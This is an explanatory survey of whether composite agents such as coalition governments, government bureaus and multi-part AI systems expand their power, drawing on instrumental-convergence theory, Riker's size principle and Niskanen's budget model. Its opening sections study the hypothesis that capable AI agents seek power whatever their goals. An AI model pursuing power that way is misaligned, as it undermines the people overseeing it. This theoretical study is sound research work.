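# Do Composite Agents Expand Their Power? Evidence from Coalitions, Bureaucracies, Firms and Veto Systems

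## What is a composite agent, and what would count as expanding its power?

A composite agent makes choices as a unit but consists of subagents, which are members with their own goals. For example, a cabinet issues a single budget, though its ministers may belong to rival parties. Parts of the cabinet that don't pursue goals, such as its filing system, are not subagents. Government bureaus, firms and alliances of states are also composite agents, as are AI systems in which several programs with separate goals settle on one action. Some subagents are themselves composite, such as a party in a governing coalition.

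Political scientists and economists have studied composite agents for decades, mostly one kind at a time and under other names. AI safety researchers came to the subject with a more general worry, since many of them expect capable agents to seek power whatever their other goals. Even if that is true of a single agent, it may not be true of one whose parts disagree.

### One purchase under different rules

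Every composite agent needs a decision rule, a procedure that turns members' preferences into one choice. Suppose Ana, Bo and Cem own a farm together, and the field next door comes up for sale. They have already agreed how to divide its use. Ana would plant wheat and come out 3,000 euros ahead after paying her share of the price. Bo would graze sheep and come out 1,000 euros ahead. Cem would mostly get more work, and counts the purchase as a loss of 2,000 euros.

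The farm buys the field under majority rule, by two votes to one, but not under unanimity, because Cem refuses. It also buys the field under bargaining, where nobody can force a deal but members may pay each other, because Ana can pay Cem 2.5. That leaves Ana and Cem with 0.5 each and Bo with 1.

If Cem instead loses 5, the three owners still get the field under majority rule, although together they are worse off by 1. They no longer get it under bargaining, because Ana and Bo gain only 4 between them and can't compensate Cem. So a composite agent can expand even when this leaves its members worse off overall, and whether it does may depend more on its decision procedure than on how much any member wants land.

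### The claim that power is useful for almost any goal

An agent that wants to cure a disease and one that wants to collect stamps have different final goals, but both benefit from money, information and continued existence. This is an example of instrumental convergence, an idea that the computer scientist Steve Omohundro and the philosopher Nick Bostrom made prominent.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects that Bostrom's wording conflates the claim that power would help with a wide range of goals with the claim that a wide range of agents will therefore pursue it. Money would help Thorstad with many things, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. An agent with several goals need not sacrifice the others to the one that power serves best. This objection seems to apply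 especially well to composite agents, which have several goals by construction, but its force depends on the decision rule. One scrupulous partner can prevent a robbery if the group requires unanimity, but two unscrupulous partners out of three can approve it under majority rule.

The most careful defence of the claim, Tarsney's *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), is more modest than the slogan. It models an agent that moves through a tree of choices and chance events towards one of a finite number of outcomes. The agent's power at any point is the range of lotteries it can still bring about, where a lottery assigns a probability to each outcome. To represent ignorance of the agent's goals, Tarsney draws its utility function at random. The draw favours no outcome over another and rules out no pattern of utilities, except that it almost never produces an agent indifferent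 to everything.

Suppose one option keeps open every lottery that its alternative does, and some others. Tarsney proves that such a random agent is more likely than not to choose the wider option. If the wider option extends the range in every direction, as extra money or energy roughly might, the agent chooses it almost surely. This result has some content, even though it may look close to a tautology, because an agent that strictly prefers the wider range will also give something up or run some risk to get it.

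Real options usually trade one ability for another. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. In one position, the agent can rule out any single outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. In another, it can raise the probability of any single outcome to 1/2, leaving 1/6 for each of the rest. An easily pleased agent, with utility 0 for one disaster and 1 for everything else, has an expected utility of 1 in the first position and 5/6 in the second. A fussy agent, with utility 1 for one outcome and 0 for everything else, has an expected utility of 1/3 in the first and 1/2 in the second. The two agents prefer different positions, so neither position is simply more powerful. Tarsney generalizes the example into a proof that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict what random agents will choose.

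He concludes that the claim contains some truth but may have little predictive value, except for agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power, who will mostly find it tempting. The claim is much less useful for predicting what agents do among many rivals, where pursuing power is risky and rules out other good things. Nearly every cabinet, bureau and firm has operated among rivals.

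### Why composites are a separate case

Tarsney's agent has a single utility function and can count on itself to use later whatever options it gains now. A member of a composite agent can't be sure the group will use new options as that member would like. Suppose the farm's owners had not agreed how to use the new field and would decide by majority vote after buying it. Bo wants sheep but expects Ana and Cem to vote for wheat. The purchase would give the farm more options, but Bo has good reason to vote against it, because Bo would pay a share of the price for a field with no sheep. So even if more options are better for an agent, they may not be better for each of its members, and Tarsney's theorems can't be extended directly to groups.

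It isn't clear that a group has a utility function. Wentworth (2019), in *Why Subagents?*, imagines a committee that must agree unanimously to any change of pizza. One member wants pepperoni and the other wants mushroom, so the committee keeps whichever pizza it already has. It is not indifferent, because an indifferent agent would be willing to swap either way. Nobody can drain the committee's money through a cycle of trades, so the usual argument that an agent must maximize a utility function or else waste resources does not apply. Wentworth also argues in the opposite direction that any preferences without cycles, however many gaps they have, match the behaviour of some committee whose members all hold vetoes. If there are finitely many options, a finite committee is enough.

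On this view, a composite agent accepts more power only when no member loses by it. But four years later, Wentworth changed his mind about how stable such committees are. *Why Not Subagents?* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2023) describes two friends, John and David, who share a pizza. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but John likes anchovy least and David likes it most. When they are offered one switch at a time, John vetoes going from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes going from anchovy to pepperoni.

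Before any offers arrive, John and David can both do better by signing a contract. John gives up his veto over the switch to anchovy with some probability, and David gives up his veto over the switch to pepperoni with another. They choose the two probabilities so that they end up with anchovy exactly as often as before. They then get mushroom less often and pepperoni more often, which they both prefer. As long as gaps of this kind remain, they can sign another such contract, and a group that signs them all behaves like a single utility maximizer.

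Wentworth and Lorell require that the members have similar beliefs about which offers will come, or some way to bet on their differences, and that the bargaining not break down. There are also ordinary obstacles, since contracts take time and money to draw up, and people who hide how much a deal is worth to them can miss deals that would have benefited everyone. Still, the revision identifies the most important factor here, which is whether members can easily strike such bargains and hold each other to them. If they can, the composite is for practical purposes one agent and Tarsney's results apply to it unchanged; otherwise, the vetoes remain. Business partners can usually go to court over a broken agreement, but parties in a coalition government usually cannot.

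In *Coalitional agency*, Ngo (2024) treats internal bargaining as normal for agents. He suggests thinking of an agent's goals as subagents that pursue their own interests, and of a general drive towards a more systematic set of goals as another party to the negotiation. Outside incentives change the bargaining positions but don't determine the result. A goal that secured its influence early may keep it even after others have become much more capable. Ngo cites companies and countries as examples, especially the United States, which began as a coalition of states and has weighed states' rights against the benefits of central power ever since. He calls the whole idea speculative and vague, and uses the examples to illustrate it without testing it against the history of firms or federations.

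Part of the idea now has a mathematical form. Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2025), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, represent each member $i$ as a probability distribution $P_i$ over outcomes, which also expresses what the member favours. The composite combines them with weights $\beta_i$ that add up to one:

$$P(o) \propto \prod_i P_i(o)^{\beta_i}$$

A member benefits if the average of $\log P_i$ is higher under the composite's distribution than under the member's own. With only two possible outcomes, two members who differ cannot both benefit. With three or more, all members can benefit, although some sets of members are so incompatible that no weights achieve this. The parallel with the farm is loose because the benefit here is a score for predictions, but it suggests why "buy or don't buy" is harder to agree on than "buy, and on what terms".

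### Two opposed expectations

One reason to expect composite agents to seek power at least as keenly as single ones is that members who share no purpose can still agree on money, staff or territory, because each has a use for them. Ana and Bo, for example, will never agree on wheat or sheep, but both want land. *Notes on Compositional Agency*, which is unsigned and undated, goes further and conjectures that members of collectives larger than about a thousand people can't communicate well enough to settle on complicated values. They therefore fall back on the simplest aim they share, which is to keep the collective in existence, probably with some power-seeking attached. The only support is a few quick examples, such as communist states that turned nationalist, so the conjecture is a guess, though it can be tested.

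The opposite expectation is that disagreement among members hinders the expansion of the whole's power. Each additional veto is another chance for refusal, and a member may refuse a gain for the whole because it would strengthen a rival. Political scientists have developed the point about vetoes at length in work on policy stability.

However, refusal preserves the existing arrangement, which doesn't always keep the farm small. Suppose the farm rents extra land on a lease that renews every year unless all three owners cancel it. Ana alone can then keep the farm large by refusing to cancel. A body that cannot agree to grow may also be unable to agree to shrink, so the predicted effect of disagreement depends on what happens by default.

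### Power outside the body and power inside it

External power is command over resources, people or decisions outside the composite agent, so the farm's external power grows when it buys the field. Internal power is one member's share of control inside the agent. If Ana buys Bo's third of the farm, the farm still has the same land, but Ana now owns two thirds of it and wins every vote weighted by ownership.

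Shares of control inside a body always add up to the whole, so they resemble a constant-sum game, where whatever one player gains the others lose. A gain from outside, by contrast, can leave every member better off. Stavrianos and Turner (2021) define a player's power in a game as the best reward the player can expect, averaged over the goals the player might have, given how the others play. They prove that in constant-sum games the players' power adds up to at least the fixed total, and to exactly that total when everyone plays a best response to everyone else. In that case, more power for one player means less for the rest. Stavrianos and Turner suspect that this scarcity disappears when all players want the same thing.

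In *Summary of the sequence*, Harris and Suo (2022) report simulations in which agents with unrelated final goals tended to compete over the means to achieve them. Those agents had no common decision rule, so the result is more relevant to how members of a composite agent might treat each other than to how the composite agent would treat outsiders. Similarly, ministers who fight over who gets the finance ministry want power within the cabinet, but the cabinet as a whole may have no interest in extending its authority.

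### What studies actually measure

No study of human institutions measures external power as such. Researchers count something narrower, usually one of these:

- Coalition size, in members, votes or seats. A bigger coalition may command more of the world outside it, or it may just divide the same spoils among more people.
- Budget. If the law obliges an office to pass its money straight on to pensioners, a larger budget adds almost nothing to what the head of the office can decide.
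- Organizational growth, in staff, assets, sales or acquisitions. This comes closest to the field next door, but a firm can double its sales in a market that triples.
- Policy change, meaning how far the law moves from the status quo. Here even the direction is uncertain: a government that abolishes its own censorship office changes policy by giving up control.
- Use of force, in wars, threats or seizures. A state that repels an invasion uses force without expanding, and the United States bought Alaska from Russia in 1867 without fighting for it.

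The measures can also move in opposite directions within one body. For example, the parties in a coalition government might block each other's reforms but hold the coalition together by funding each other's favourite projects. A researcher who counts new laws would call that government paralysed, while one who adds up its spending would call it expansive. Both could be right, but they still wouldn't know whether the government is more likely to go to war.

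## Do winning coalitions grow beyond the size they need?

Coalition size is the easiest of these measures to count, and it has the most precise theory. In *The Theory of Political Coalitions* (1962), the American political scientist William Riker argued that a coalition stops admitting members once it has enough to win, which he called the size principle. His theory assumes that politicians want to win. He considered the desire for power as an alternative motive but rejected it as too ambiguous and poorly supported.

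### Why an extra member costs something

*Looking for "a genuine science of Politics"* (Damiani, 2026), a history of Riker's book, sets out the book's four assumptions. The game is zero-sum, so the winners gain exactly what the losers lose. Players can make side payments, such as money, a ministry or a promise about a later vote. They are rational, meaning they choose the larger payoff, and they have perfect information about each other's moves. Riker claimed that under these conditions "only minimum winning coalitions occur".

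In a game with five players, for example, any three can take 15 from each of the other two and gain 10 each. Any four can take 20 from the fifth and gain 5 each. All five together gain nothing, because there is nobody to take from. Adding a fourth member therefore hurts the first three, since they have to give the newcomer a share and can no longer take from that player.

The economist Anthony Downs had assumed that parties maximize votes, so a party with 55% of the vote would still want 65%. Riker's principle implies that it wouldn't, at least if it had to attract the extra voters with promises that came at its existing supporters' expense.

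Riker drew examples from American history. After the War of 1812 the Federalist Party collapsed, and nearly every politician belonged to the Democratic-Republicans. Riker argued that the party then contained too many conflicting interests to satisfy any of them, so it fell apart, and that Andrew Jackson, who became president in 1829, rebuilt a smaller majority by driving out some of his nominal supporters. Riker explained the collapse of victorious wartime alliances, such as those of 1815 and 1945, in the same way. Hardin (1976), in *Hollow Victory*, called this evidence anecdotal. It is also ambiguous, since an alliance may dissolve simply because it has defeated its enemy.

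### Minimal coalitions and the smallest one

Suppose four parties hold 42, 28, 18 and 12 of the 100 seats in a parliament, and a government needs 51 votes. Eight combinations of parties reach 51. Four of them are minimal winning coalitions, which means that they can't spare any member:

| Coalition | Seats | Largest party's share of the spoils, if partners divide them by seats |
|---|---|---|
| 42 + 12 | 54 | 78% |
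| 28 + 18 + 12 | 58 | 0% |
| 42 + 18 | 60 | 70% |
| 42 + 28 | 70 | 60% |

Each of the other four combinations could lose a party and still win. For example, the parties with 42, 28 and 18 seats have 88 together and could drop either of the two smaller parties.

Only the coalition of 42 and 12 is also of minimum size, meaning that no other winning coalition has fewer seats. Researchers have tested both versions of Riker's principle, and a cabinet can easily satisfy the looser one without satisfying the stricter one. For example, the coalition of 42 and 28 has nineteen more seats than it needs, but it loses its majority if either party leaves.

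The stricter prediction also needs an assumption about how the partners divide the spoils. If they divide them in proportion to their seats, the largest party gets its biggest share by joining with the smallest party. The smallest party also gets slightly more this way (22%) than in the coalition of three (21%), so both prefer it. But the largest party needs only one partner, and any of the other three is enough to win. The smallest party, with 12 seats, could therefore demand as much as the party with 28 would, and then the largest party would no longer have a reason to choose it.

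The presidential election of 1824 gave Riker an almost perfect example of a winning coalition no larger than it needed to be. No candidate won a majority of the electors, so the House of Representatives had to choose, with one vote for each of the 24 states. By Riker's count, John Quincy Adams could rely on 9 states, Andrew Jackson on 7, and William Crawford and Henry Clay on 4 each. Adams and Clay joined forces, which gave them exactly the 13 states they needed, and Clay became secretary of state.

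### Reasons to keep a margin

A coalition of 54 can lose three votes and still reach the 51 it needs. If each member independently deserts one time in twenty, the coalition will fall short about 28% of the time. A coalition of 42 and 18, with the same desertion rate, will fall short less than once in a thousand votes. The 42-seat party's share drops from 78% to 70% in the larger coalition, but the party is much more likely to receive it. In practice, rebels tend to desert together, so spare seats protect a leader less than they do in this calculation.

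Riker accepted that uncertainty makes coalitions larger. In his example, two blocs of 48 players compete for five independents, and each bloc needs three of them for a majority of 101. He argued that each bloc should make offers to four or five, since neither can be sure whom it has won over. Damiani points out that Riker never explained why a leader wouldn't make three better offers instead. More seriously, uncertainty can explain away almost any oversized coalition, so his principle is very hard to refute unless someone measures the uncertainty separately.

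Buying more votes than a majority requires can cost less than buying a bare majority. Groseclose and Snyder (1996), in *Buying Supermajorities*, model two rivals who buy votes in turn, where the losing side gets a last chance to break up the winner's coalition. Suppose a lobbyist wants a committee of three to pass a bill, an opponent will spend up to 12,000 euros to stop it, and the members don't care either way. If the lobbyist pays only two members, the opponent can get the third for next to nothing and needs just one more. The lobbyist therefore has to pay each of the two 12,000, or 24,000 in total. If the lobbyist pays all three, the opponent has to win over two of them, so 6,000 each is enough, or 18,000 in total.

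Jeffrey Banks later found a counterexample to one of the model's results. Groseclose and Snyder (2000) repaired the result by adding an assumption and still argued that minimal winning coalitions should be rare where people buy votes.

*Coalition formation theories revisited* (Chua and Felsenthal, 2006) sets out and tests another reason for admitting an unnecessary partner, suggested by the game theorist Robert Aumann. The extra partner can increase the leader's power within the coalition. In the coalition of 42 and 12, either party can bring down the government by leaving. If the party with 18 joins them, the largest party can still do so alone, but neither small partner can. Aumann measured this power with the Shapley–Shubik index, which is the share of all possible joining orders in which a party turns a losing group into a winning one. The largest party scores 1/2 in the coalition of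 two and 2/3 in the coalition of three. So a leader might give away some of the spoils to make every partner replaceable.

### The dispute over the proof

Riker's mathematics drew criticism before the book came out. Oskar Morgenstern, one of the founders of game theory, advised Princeton University Press against publishing it and found its outline of the theory "full of misunderstandings and gaps". Yale published it instead.

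Butterworth (1971), in *A Research Note on the Size of Winning Coalitions*, started the public dispute by objecting that a member facing expulsion may pay the others to let it stay. Damiani, in *The Development of Positive Political Theory*, explains the objection with the five-player game described above. Four players have formed a coalition and receive 5 each. Three of them could expel the fourth and receive 10 each, but the fourth would then fall from 5 to −15. If the fourth instead pays each of the others 6 to stay, they end up with 11 each and the fourth with −13, so all four do better than they would under expulsion. Butterworth concluded that the number of players who gain has an upper limit, but that the winning coalition may still be larger than it needs to be.

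Riker replied that three players would then receive 33, although the rules give any three players only 30. This reply is weak, because 30 is what three players can secure by themselves, and a fourth player can still give them more.

Shepsle (1974), in *On the Size of Winning Coalitions*, offered a better defence. He complained that neither side had said what makes an outcome stable. On one reasonable definition, an outcome is stable only if every objection to it has an answer, and in this game only coalitions of minimum size meet that test. His rejoinder to Butterworth, *Minimum Winning Coalitions Reconsidered* (1974), adds that the fifth player, who is left out of Butterworth's deal and loses 20, can break it up. This player could offer two of the winners 12 each to form a new coalition of three, and would still keep 6. The two winners would accept because they get only 11 each under Butterworth's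 deal. But Shepsle thought the game only pushes coalitions towards the minimum size and doesn't keep them there.

Richard McKelvey and Richard Smith then proved the principle for a broad class of games, on the condition that no group inside a coalition receives less than it could get by itself. Butterworth's deal fails this condition, because the fourth player and any two of the others receive 9 between them when they could get 30 by themselves. However, the proof adds little to the condition, because the size principle follows from it immediately, as Shepsle noted.

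Hardin found that Riker's original argument succeeds without such help only in a narrow class of games. Frohlich (1975), in *The Instability of Minimum Winning Coalitions*, had reached much the same conclusion a year earlier. The argument requires that the losers have nothing to gain by combining. In the five-player game they do gain, since a lone loser loses 20 but two losers together lose only 15 each. A fourth member who would otherwise lose 15 is therefore willing to pay up to 15 to stay in. The other three could then share as much as 35, compared with 30 if they expel the fourth.

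If two losers also lost 20 each, three winners would get 40. A fourth member could offer them at most 40 to stay, so they would have no reason to accept. In politics, losers can often help each other, for example by running a joint opposition, so the condition probably fails in many of the cases Riker wanted to explain.

Damiani also describes a 1989 model by David Baron and John Ferejohn that predicts small coalitions for a different reason. In the model, one member of a legislature proposes how to divide a sum of money. If the other members can't amend the proposal, a bare majority shares the money and the rest get nothing. If they can amend it, the majority shares the money more evenly, and everybody gets something when the legislature is small and its members are very impatient. Coalition size in this model therefore depends on procedure as well as on the number of votes needed.

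### What legislatures and cabinets do

Votes in the US House of Representatives differ sharply from Riker's prediction. David Koehler had argued that they fit it, but Hardin put the average winning side in Koehler's data at about 74%. Hardin also noted that more than a fifth of House votes were nearly unanimous, and he left these out of his own table.

However, a yes vote doesn't show that a member received anything for it. Aldrich, Ramjug and Whyman (2024), in *Power and Policy in Congress*, study House votes on the final passage of bills from 1881 to 2021. They point out that members can then choose only between the bill and the status quo, so bills usually get considerably more than the 218 votes now needed for a majority. A Speaker may design a bill for 218 likely supporters and also get votes from many others who merely prefer it to existing law. Large majorities are therefore good evidence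 that lawmaking in the House is not zero-sum, but weaker evidence of how many members a leader sets out to recruit.

Cabinets are a closer test, because coalition partners must share a limited number of ministries. Improta (2023), in *Preliminary Insights into the Formation of Minimal Winning Coalitions in Western Europe*, classified 698 cabinets in 20 countries between 1945 and 2021. Oversized coalitions made up 31%, minimal winning coalitions 28.5%, and single-party majority cabinets 16.5%. About 24% were minority cabinets, with slightly more single-party than multiparty ones. In an earlier count covering 17 countries, Paul Mitchell and Benjamin Nyblade found that 30.5% of cabinets were minimal winning coalitions.

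Just under half of the coalitions with a majority, then, were minimal winning. Random choice could produce a similar rate. In the parliament of 42, 28, 18 and 12, half of the winning combinations are minimal, so a leader who picked one at random would form a minimal winning coalition about as often.

The minority cabinets are a separate problem for Riker's theory because they are smaller than winning seems to require. They survive on votes from parties that hold no ministries, so the coalition that passes laws is larger than the one that shares the ministries.

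Improta also found large differences between countries. Nearly 80% of cabinets in Austria and Germany were minimal winning, but none were in Switzerland, Spain or Malta. Oversized coalitions became more common in 1970–1989 and again from 2008, both periods of economic trouble. Improta suggests that parties in a crisis may want extra partners to share the responsibility. If so, holding office was partly a burden in those years, and an extra partner took on some of the blame as well as some of the ministries.

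Chua and Felsenthal compared several theories on the same elections, in eight European countries and Israel. Predicting the exact coalition is a harder test than counting types of cabinet, because there can be hundreds of possibilities. After the Israeli election of 1996, the leading party belonged to 739 possible winning coalitions. Aumann's hypothesis made the fewest correct predictions. The minimum size principle did better, and so did the theory that parties next to each other on the left–right scale form the coalition with the smallest ideological spread. In an earlier study of nine countries, 85 of 108 majority coalitions consisted entirely of parties adjacent on that scale.

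If the four parties in the example sat in the order 18, 42, 28 and 12, the smallest coalition would have to skip over a party, and 42 + 18 would look more natural. In the follow-up *Do voting power considerations explain the formation of political coalitions?*, Chua and Felsenthal (2008) used a different measure of voting power. It did about as well as ideological spread, but only after they restricted the choice to coalitions of neighbouring parties. Size therefore seems to matter mostly among partners who can agree on policy.

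### Keeping members out and taking from outsiders

Even where the size principle holds, it only describes when a coalition stops admitting members. A coalition that stays small doesn't necessarily take less from everyone else. In the five-player game, three winners take 30 from the losers, four take 20, and five take nothing. Members keep the coalition small so that there are more people to take from. Riker limits the taking only by assuming that the losers would rather accept the decision than leave the body altogether.

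These losers sit in the same parliament as the winners. In Riker's model, a winning coalition therefore gains internal power, but the parliament as a whole cannot gain at the expense of the outside world. The best size for a coalition may well be different when it can gain external power. If four partners can conquer a province that three could not, the coalition is worth more with four members. Riker allowed for such cases, and his reasoning then implies that the coalition keeps growing until its value peaks. Selectorate theory addresses a separate question, whether leaders who depend on a small coalition are more likely to go to war. How much coalition partners spend is also a separate question.

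The principle also assumes a decision rule that lets some members lose. Under unanimity, the smallest winning coalition is everybody, so two of the farm's three owners could not vote to enrich themselves at the third's expense.

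## Do government bureaus maximize their budgets?

Government bureaus usually know far more about their own costs than the legislatures that fund them, whereas Riker assumed that all players have perfect information. The economist William Niskanen argued that bureaus use this advantage to grow. Each bureau is part of a larger composite agent, the state, which also grows if the bureau's bigger budget comes from taxpayers. If the money comes from another bureau, power only shifts within the state.

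Niskanen first described his budget-maximizing model in *The Peculiar Economics of Bureaucracy* (1968) and developed it in his book *Bureaucracy and Representative Government* (1971). He listed what a senior official might want, including salary, perks, reputation, power, patronage and ease of making changes, and argued that all of these increase with the bureau's total budget. Even officials who care little about money would want a larger budget, because they need one to do more good. Niskanen therefore assumed that officials maximize their budget, as long as it covers the cost of what they have promised to deliver.

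### An all-or-nothing offer

Suppose a bureau resurfaces $Q$ kilometres of road a year. Its sponsor, the legislature that funds it, values this work (in thousands of euros) at

$$V(Q) = 100Q - 0.5Q^2$$

The first kilometre is worth almost 100, and each further kilometre is worth about 1 less than the one before. Every kilometre costs 60. The efficient output is 40 kilometres, because beyond that point another kilometre is worth less than it costs. If the sponsor could buy 40 kilometres at cost, it would pay 2,400 for work worth 3,200 and gain a surplus of 800.

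But only the bureau knows that a kilometre costs 60. It also doesn't sell its work by the kilometre. It offers a whole programme for a whole budget, and the sponsor must either accept or go without. The sponsor accepts any programme worth at least its price, so the bureau can ask for a budget equal to $V(Q)$. This budget has to cover the cost:

$$100Q - 0.5Q^2 \geq 60Q, \quad \text{so} \quad Q \leq 80$$

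The bureau therefore offers 80 kilometres, twice the efficient output, for a budget of 4,800. The work is worth exactly 4,800 to the sponsor, so the sponsor gets no surplus. The bureau builds every kilometre as cheaply as possible, but the last one costs 60 and is worth only 20. The loss of 800 on the second 40 kilometres cancels the surplus of 800 on the first 40.

If a kilometre costs only 40, the efficient output is 60. The bureau could cover its costs on up to 120 kilometres, but it stops at 100, where the sponsor has no use for more road and the budget reaches its maximum of 5,000. The work costs 4,000, which leaves slack of 1,000. Niskanen called such slack "fat" and thought the bureau would not help outside analysts find it, because a bureau has no incentive to know or reveal its lowest possible cost.

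The model also predicts when a bureau will economize. At a cost of 60, the bureau has a good reason to find savings, because cutting the cost to 50 would let it expand from 80 kilometres to 100. Any further savings would add nothing to its budget.

The bureau also gains from advertising. If it persuades the sponsor that the first kilometre is worth 110, the efficient output rises from 40 to 50, but the bureau's output rises from 80 to 100 and its budget from 4,800 to 6,000. Niskanen expected officials to spend much of their time on such promotion, with support from the suppliers and workers who would benefit.

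### Officials who prefer slack or interesting work

The economist David Friedman compares two officials in *Why Bureaucrats don't Maximize their Budgets*. Abe has a budget of $10 million but must spend $9.9 million on paper for tax forms, which leaves $100,000 for his salary, his secretary and his office rent. Bernie has a budget of $1 million and no duties. Most people would rather be Bernie, although Abe's budget is ten times as large.

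Jean-Luc Migué and Gérard Bélanger had made this point formally in 1974. They proposed that officials maximize the discretionary budget, which is the total budget minus the lowest cost of producing what the sponsor expects. Officials can't legally take this money home, but they can spend it on extra staff, better offices or an easier working life.

In the road example, where resurfacing a kilometre costs 60, a bureau that can still make an all-or-nothing offer gets the most slack by resurfacing 40 kilometres. It asks for 3,200, spends 2,400 on roads and has 800 left. The output is efficient and the budget is a third smaller than the 4,800 in Niskanen's model, but the sponsor still pays 80 per kilometre for work that costs 60. An official who cares about both slack and output might choose something in between, such as 60 kilometres for 4,200, with slack of 600.

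Weimer, a political scientist who studied under Niskanen, recalls that Niskanen was already uneasy about his model in the 1970s. In the most common case, the model implied that bureaus produce too much but do so efficiently, and Niskanen had seen plenty of inefficiency in government. He included the discretionary budget in a revised model in 1975. In *A Reassessment*, Niskanen (1996) wrote that economists should drop budget maximization entirely and assume that officials maximize the discretionary budget. He suspected that his years as a defence analyst had misled him, because military officers can win promotion only within their own service and so may have unusually strong reasons to want that service to grow.

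Niskanen still allowed for officials devoted to their bureau's work, whom Anthony Downs had called zealots. A zealot in charge of the road bureau would spend all the slack on resurfacing more roads, reaching 80 kilometres as in the original model. But Niskanen thought zealots usually lose to colleagues and politicians who want the money for other uses.

The British political scientist Patrick Dunleavy departed further from the original model by separating the money a bureau spends on its own staff and offices from the money it passes on to contractors, benefit claimants or other public bodies. Senior officials gain something from the first kind but very little from the second, so the head of a pensions office has little reason to fight for higher pensions.

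Dunleavy also argued that senior officials care more about the kind of work they do than about how much money they control. They like giving policy advice in small, collegial offices close to ministers, and they dislike managing large staffs doing routine work. They therefore engage in what Dunleavy called bureau-shaping, which means they try to reshape their bureaus and are often willing to hand off the routine work. Such officials might choose to shrink their own bureaus.

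From 1988, the British government moved much of its routine work, such as paying benefits, into separate executive agencies. This is roughly what bureau-shaping officials would have wanted, but ministers wanted it too, so it is hard to tell how much the officials' preferences mattered.

### A sponsor that bargains

In Niskanen's model, the sponsor lets the bureau find out the most the sponsor would pay for any amount of work, then accepts an offer that leaves it with no net benefit. *Bureaucrats, Legislators, and the Size of Government* (Miller and Moe 1983) points out that a real legislature makes the final decision on the budget and would be unlikely to behave this way.

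Niskanen's explanation was that legislators who especially value a service tend to join the committee that oversees it, and that the full legislature can often only vote yes or no on the committee's proposal. Miller and Moe reply that in that case the committee makes the all-or-nothing offer, so the legislature's own organization is at least partly to blame. They add that research on budgeting in Congress had found appropriations committees to be rather frugal.

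Their own model keeps the budget-maximizing bureau but lets the sponsor pay a flat price per unit and choose how many units to buy. Suppose the sponsor first reveals how much road it would buy at each price, which in the example is $100 - p$ kilometres at a price of $p$ per kilometre. The bureau then sets the price that brings in the largest budget while covering its cost. If it didn't have to cover its cost, it would charge 50 and sell 50 kilometres. If a kilometre costs 60, it has to charge 60, and the sponsor buys the efficient 40 kilometres. If a kilometre costs 40, the bureau can pretend that it costs 50. The sponsor then buys only 50 kilometres when 60 would be efficient, so the bureau is too small even though its head still wants the largest possible budget.

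The sponsor does better by concealing its demand and asking the bureau how much it would supply at each price. At any price, the bureau gets the largest budget by promising as much as that price will cover, so its answers reveal its true costs. The sponsor can then pay the true cost per kilometre and buy the efficient amount.

| | Kilometres and budget if each kilometre costs 60 | Kilometres and budget if each kilometre costs 40 |
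|---|---|---|
| Efficient output, bought at cost | 40 for 2,400 | 60 for 2,400 |
| Niskanen's all-or-nothing offer | 80 for 4,800 | 100 for 5,000 |
| Sponsor pays per kilometre and reveals its demand | 40 for 2,400 | 50 for 2,500 |
| Sponsor pays per kilometre and conceals its demand | 40 for 2,400 | 60 for 2,400 |

The bureau has the same goal in the last three rows, but its output at a cost of 40 ranges from 50 to 100 kilometres. The sponsor in the last row is ignorant but still gets an efficient result, so private information alone doesn't make a bureau too large.

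A bureau that wants slack behaves differently in this model. If a kilometre costs 60 and the sponsor reveals its demand, such a bureau asks for 80 per kilometre and resurfaces only 20 kilometres, half the efficient output, because it makes more on each one. Miller and Moe note that a private contractor with a monopoly would do the same. They therefore doubt that replacing bureaus with contractors would generally help, although Niskanen and many other economists had recommended it.

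A legislature that commits to a price and hides its demand may be as unrealistic as Niskanen's passive one, and Miller and Moe present these cases as extremes. But the comparison shows that Niskanen's prediction depends heavily on the all-or-nothing offer.

The offer is also weaker if the sponsor has a fallback. Suppose the bureau must resurface 20 kilometres for 1,200 if the sponsor rejects its proposal. That would give the sponsor a surplus of 600, so it will reject any proposal that leaves it with less. The most the bureau can get is 60 kilometres for 3,600, compared with 80 kilometres when the alternative was nothing. If the fallback is 40 kilometres at cost, the bureau can't expand at all.

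A generous fallback has the opposite effect. If last year's programme of 60 kilometres for 3,600 continues automatically, the budget stays large. The sponsor would prefer 40 kilometres, but the bureau has no reason to propose a cut. The farm's lease continues in the same way, because it renews unless all the owners cancel it. Thomas Romer and Howard Rosenthal developed this analysis of fallback budgets and tested it on American schools.

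### Whether officials gain from growth

Niskanen's result requires an official who gains personally from a larger budget, costs that only the bureau knows, and a sponsor too weak to bargain. *The Budget-maximizing bureaucrat* (Blais and Dion 1991) collects appraisals and evidence from the first two decades of research on the theory. Weimer calls the record mixed and says it is hard to interpret because any test of what officials want must also assume something about how their sponsor oversees them.

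The most direct test of the personal motive is whether agency growth raises employees' pay, and there is little evidence that it does. *Agency Growth, Salaries and the Protected Bureaucrat* (Johnson and Libecap 1989) found no significant positive relationship between the growth of US federal agencies and their employees' salaries. *Explaining the Success of Federal Employees as an Interest Group* (Johnson and Libecap 1994) describes the study in more detail. The study compared pay growth across 45 agencies, using a sample of 15,000 white-collar employees in 1980 and 1985 and allowing for differences between individual employees. Agency growth significantly raised pay in only one of numerous tests. Even there, an agency would have had to double in size for its salaries to rise by 4.4% relative to those in an agency that didn't grow. The effect disappeared without the Department of Defense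 in the sample.

Civil service rules explain much of this. Congress sets most white-collar pay on a national scale, so a growing agency can't simply pay its staff more. Promotion depends heavily on seniority, and outsiders can enter at many levels, so new senior posts don't necessarily go to existing staff. Johnson and Libecap also found no significant link between growth of the whole federal workforce and the size of subsequent general pay rises between 1949 and 1990.

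These results are about ordinary employees, but Niskanen's theory is about the people who run bureaus. The head of a bureau might still gain reputation, influence or a better job elsewhere from its growth. The pay data can't rule this out, but they remove the simplest reason to think everyone in a bureau wants it to grow.

Voting is a less direct test. If government growth raised their pay, federal employees would have a stronger reason than other people to vote. They do vote more often, but they also tend to be better educated and differ in other ways that affect turnout. Allowing for these differences, Johnson and Libecap estimated that federal employees were 1.6% more likely to vote than private employees in 1984 and 1.1% less likely in 1986, though neither difference was statistically significant. State and local government employees were 4% to 9% more likely to vote than private employees.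 Johnson and Libecap suggest that this is partly because their jobs were less secure after a change of government.

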